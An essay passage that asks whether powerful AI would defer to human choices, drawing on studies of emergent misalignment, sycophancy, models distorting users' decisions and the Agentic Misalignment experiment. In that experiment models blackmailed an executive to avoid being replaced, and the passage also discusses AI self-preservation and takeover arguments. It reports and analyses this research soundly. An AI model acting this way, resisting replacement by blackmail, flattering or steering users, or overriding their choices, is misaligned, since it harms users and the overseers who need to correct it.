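Companies then train the model further to make one sort of response much more likely. This training can be surprisingly easy to undo. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples didn't mention politics or power, yet the model then gave harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did this on those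 questions. The respect a model learns from human writing seems to be one of many ways of behaving that it can adopt.

Some developers have tried to teach deference directly. In its 2026 constitution, which it uses to shape the character of its Claude models, Anthropic tells them to respect users' right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". That is close to the definition of deference. If the training works, and keeps working in models much more capable than people, it matters less in this case whether such a mind would lack this respect by default.

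Training might count as a form of dependence, since developers correct a model's behaviour many thousands of times, but it differs from a hunter's dependence on a partner. The hunter already has aims of his own, and the partner can refuse to help with them, whereas developers change the model itself. Developers are also the stronger party, so the model may learn only to comply with whoever corrects it, as Tomasello thought children do when they obey adults.

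On the other hand, people who rate a model's answers can mark down any that lecture or patronise them. This is a kind of pushback, but a rater usually spends only a few minutes on an answer and never learns how the advice turned out. Competition between companies is closer to partner choice. A customer who finds a chatbot bossy can switch to another, just as the bank customers of 1803 could take their money elsewhere. This gives companies a reason to build AIs that don't nag, as long as customers have alternatives and notice when an AI is steering them.

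AIs may come to need one another and so learn to respect one another. That respect could still exclude humans, much as planters who were scrupulous about one another's honour did not extend the same respect to the workers they enslaved.

### What language models do

Experiments on recent language models have had mixed results. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a game in which each player could keep 100 points or put them into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, contributed 20 per cent. Models that reason at length, like o1, were generally less cooperative across six games, including a dictator game. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its answer also made it less cooperative. This fits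 Soares's worry about reflection, although the models may have treated the game as a problem to solve by scoring the most points.

It would be more worrying if a model's respect for others depended on how clever they were. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues asked models to choose between saving humans and saving animals. The models usually favoured humans, but this preference disappeared when the human and the animal were described as equally capable. When the animal was described as more capable, the models tended to save it instead. A much more capable AI that kept this attitude would rank people well below itself. However, the choices were hypothetical and were about whose life to save, not who should decide.

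*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to deference, namely whether assistants leave important decisions to the user, avoid trying to change the user's values, ask when a request is unclear, and support the user's control in three other ways. The assistants' support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values. More capable models were not consistently better, which counts against the hope that respect comes with intelligence.

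Many models err in the other direction and agree with users too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed people's actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Telling a man that his plan is brilliant deprives him of an honest opinion, though it may look like respect for his choice. The architects in Cologne who advised strangers against impatient options, but left those options open, served them better than such praise would have.

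*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for cases where the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by writing a message to a partner that the user then apparently sent word for word. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations contained a severe case. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm. If people like an AI that takes over their decisions, neither their ratings nor their freedom to switch to a competitor will make it stop.

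Models have also tried to override people's decisions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of email at a fictional company. Each model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, although the choice of software was plainly the company's to make. The scenario was contrived to leave the model few other ways to prevent its replacement, and Anthropic has since reported that its newer models almost never attempt blackmail. Developers can evidently train out a particular behaviour, but newer models may also recognise such a famous test.

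All these models ran on computers that people controlled, so the experiments can't show how an AI would treat people who had no power over it. But researchers could at least make a model the stronger party by giving it Bartling's choice between correcting a worker's mistake about the odds and taking away his gamble. They could then vary whether the worker could complain, how capable he seemed, and the model's confidence that he was wrong.

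### Mothers and babies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI would not be kind. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, but what it ends up wanting may be only loosely related to that behaviour. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, but people invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude that such an AI could find or make something that suited it better than keeping people as workers, trading partners or pets.

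If they are right, there is little point in asking whether the AI would let people choose. But their case against dependence holds even if they are wrong about kindness, because an AI that could do everything people do at lower cost would have no practical reason to keep people willing to cooperate.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, hopes that kindness would be enough. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he said that any smart AI would quickly develop the aims of staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). He suggested giving AIs something like maternal instincts. He said that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. According to Entrepreneur, he admitted that he didn't know how to give AIs such instincts technically.

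Hinton is right that the strong sometimes serve the weak without fearing them. But the main thing a baby controls is when its mother sleeps. It has no say in whether it gets a bath or an injection, and nobody thinks it should. Hinton said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," which leaves out the possibility of AI letting him run his own life. Babies also grow up, but next to a superintelligence, people might never seem mature enough to decide for themselves. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

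E. M. Forster imagined care of this kind in his story *The Machine Stops* (1909). When a woman mentions during a call that she feels unwell, an apparatus drops from the ceiling and treats her, not unkindly, while she lies there powerless.

Hinton also has an answer to Soares's worry about reflection. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying that most of these AI mothers would not want to lose their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. That motive might well protect their care for people, but it could weaken their deference to people's choices. An AI that wanted above all to keep people alive might notice that letting them climb mountains was killing some of them, and stop letting them.

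### In case someone stronger comes

A powerful AI might still have a selfish reason to respect people. However strong it became, it could not rule out the existence of something stronger, such as an AI built by another civilisation. If a stronger party judged it by how it had treated the weak, respecting people would be a form of insurance. Barry's point about the arrival of a more advanced species applies to AIs too.

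Let *c* be the share of its resources that the AI would give up by respecting people, *p* the chance that it meets a stronger party, and *L* the share of its resources it would lose if that party treated it badly. Let *r* be the chance that the stronger party spares only those who respected the weak, and *s* the chance that it spares only those who didn't, perhaps because it despises waste. Respecting people pays if

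*p*(*r* − *s*)*L* > *c*.

If *c* is a millionth, *L* is a half and *r* exceeds *s* by 0.1, the AI should respect people as long as the chance of meeting a stronger party is above one in 50,000. So when the AI gives up very little by respecting people, even a remote chance of such a meeting might be reason enough to do it. But if the AI has no idea what the stronger party would reward, *r* equals *s* and it has no reason to respect people.

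*r* might be larger because the stronger party would face the same uncertainty. If everyone fears someone stronger, everyone has some reason to support a rule that protects the weak. But as with the folk theorems, other rules could be self-sustaining in the same way, including "obey those above you and use those below you". A stronger party might also side with the AI. Readers of stories in which a created species overthrows its makers often sympathise with the species if its makers treated it badly.

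At best, this argument gives the AI a reason for caution. The AI would respect people only as far as it thought a judge would check, and a judge who cared about welfare might be satisfied if people were well fed but made no decisions for themselves.

People have long believed in such judges, and the belief seems to have some effect on how they behave. Purzycki and colleagues (2016), in *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, had 591 people in eight communities divide coins in private. Those who thought their god knew more about people's thoughts and punished wrongdoing more gave a few more coins to distant strangers of the same religion. In the 1780s, Thomas Jefferson wrote about slavery, "I tremble for my country when I reflect that God is just." He thought that masters and slaves might one day change places and that God could not take the masters'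 side, yet he later freed only a handful of the people he owned.
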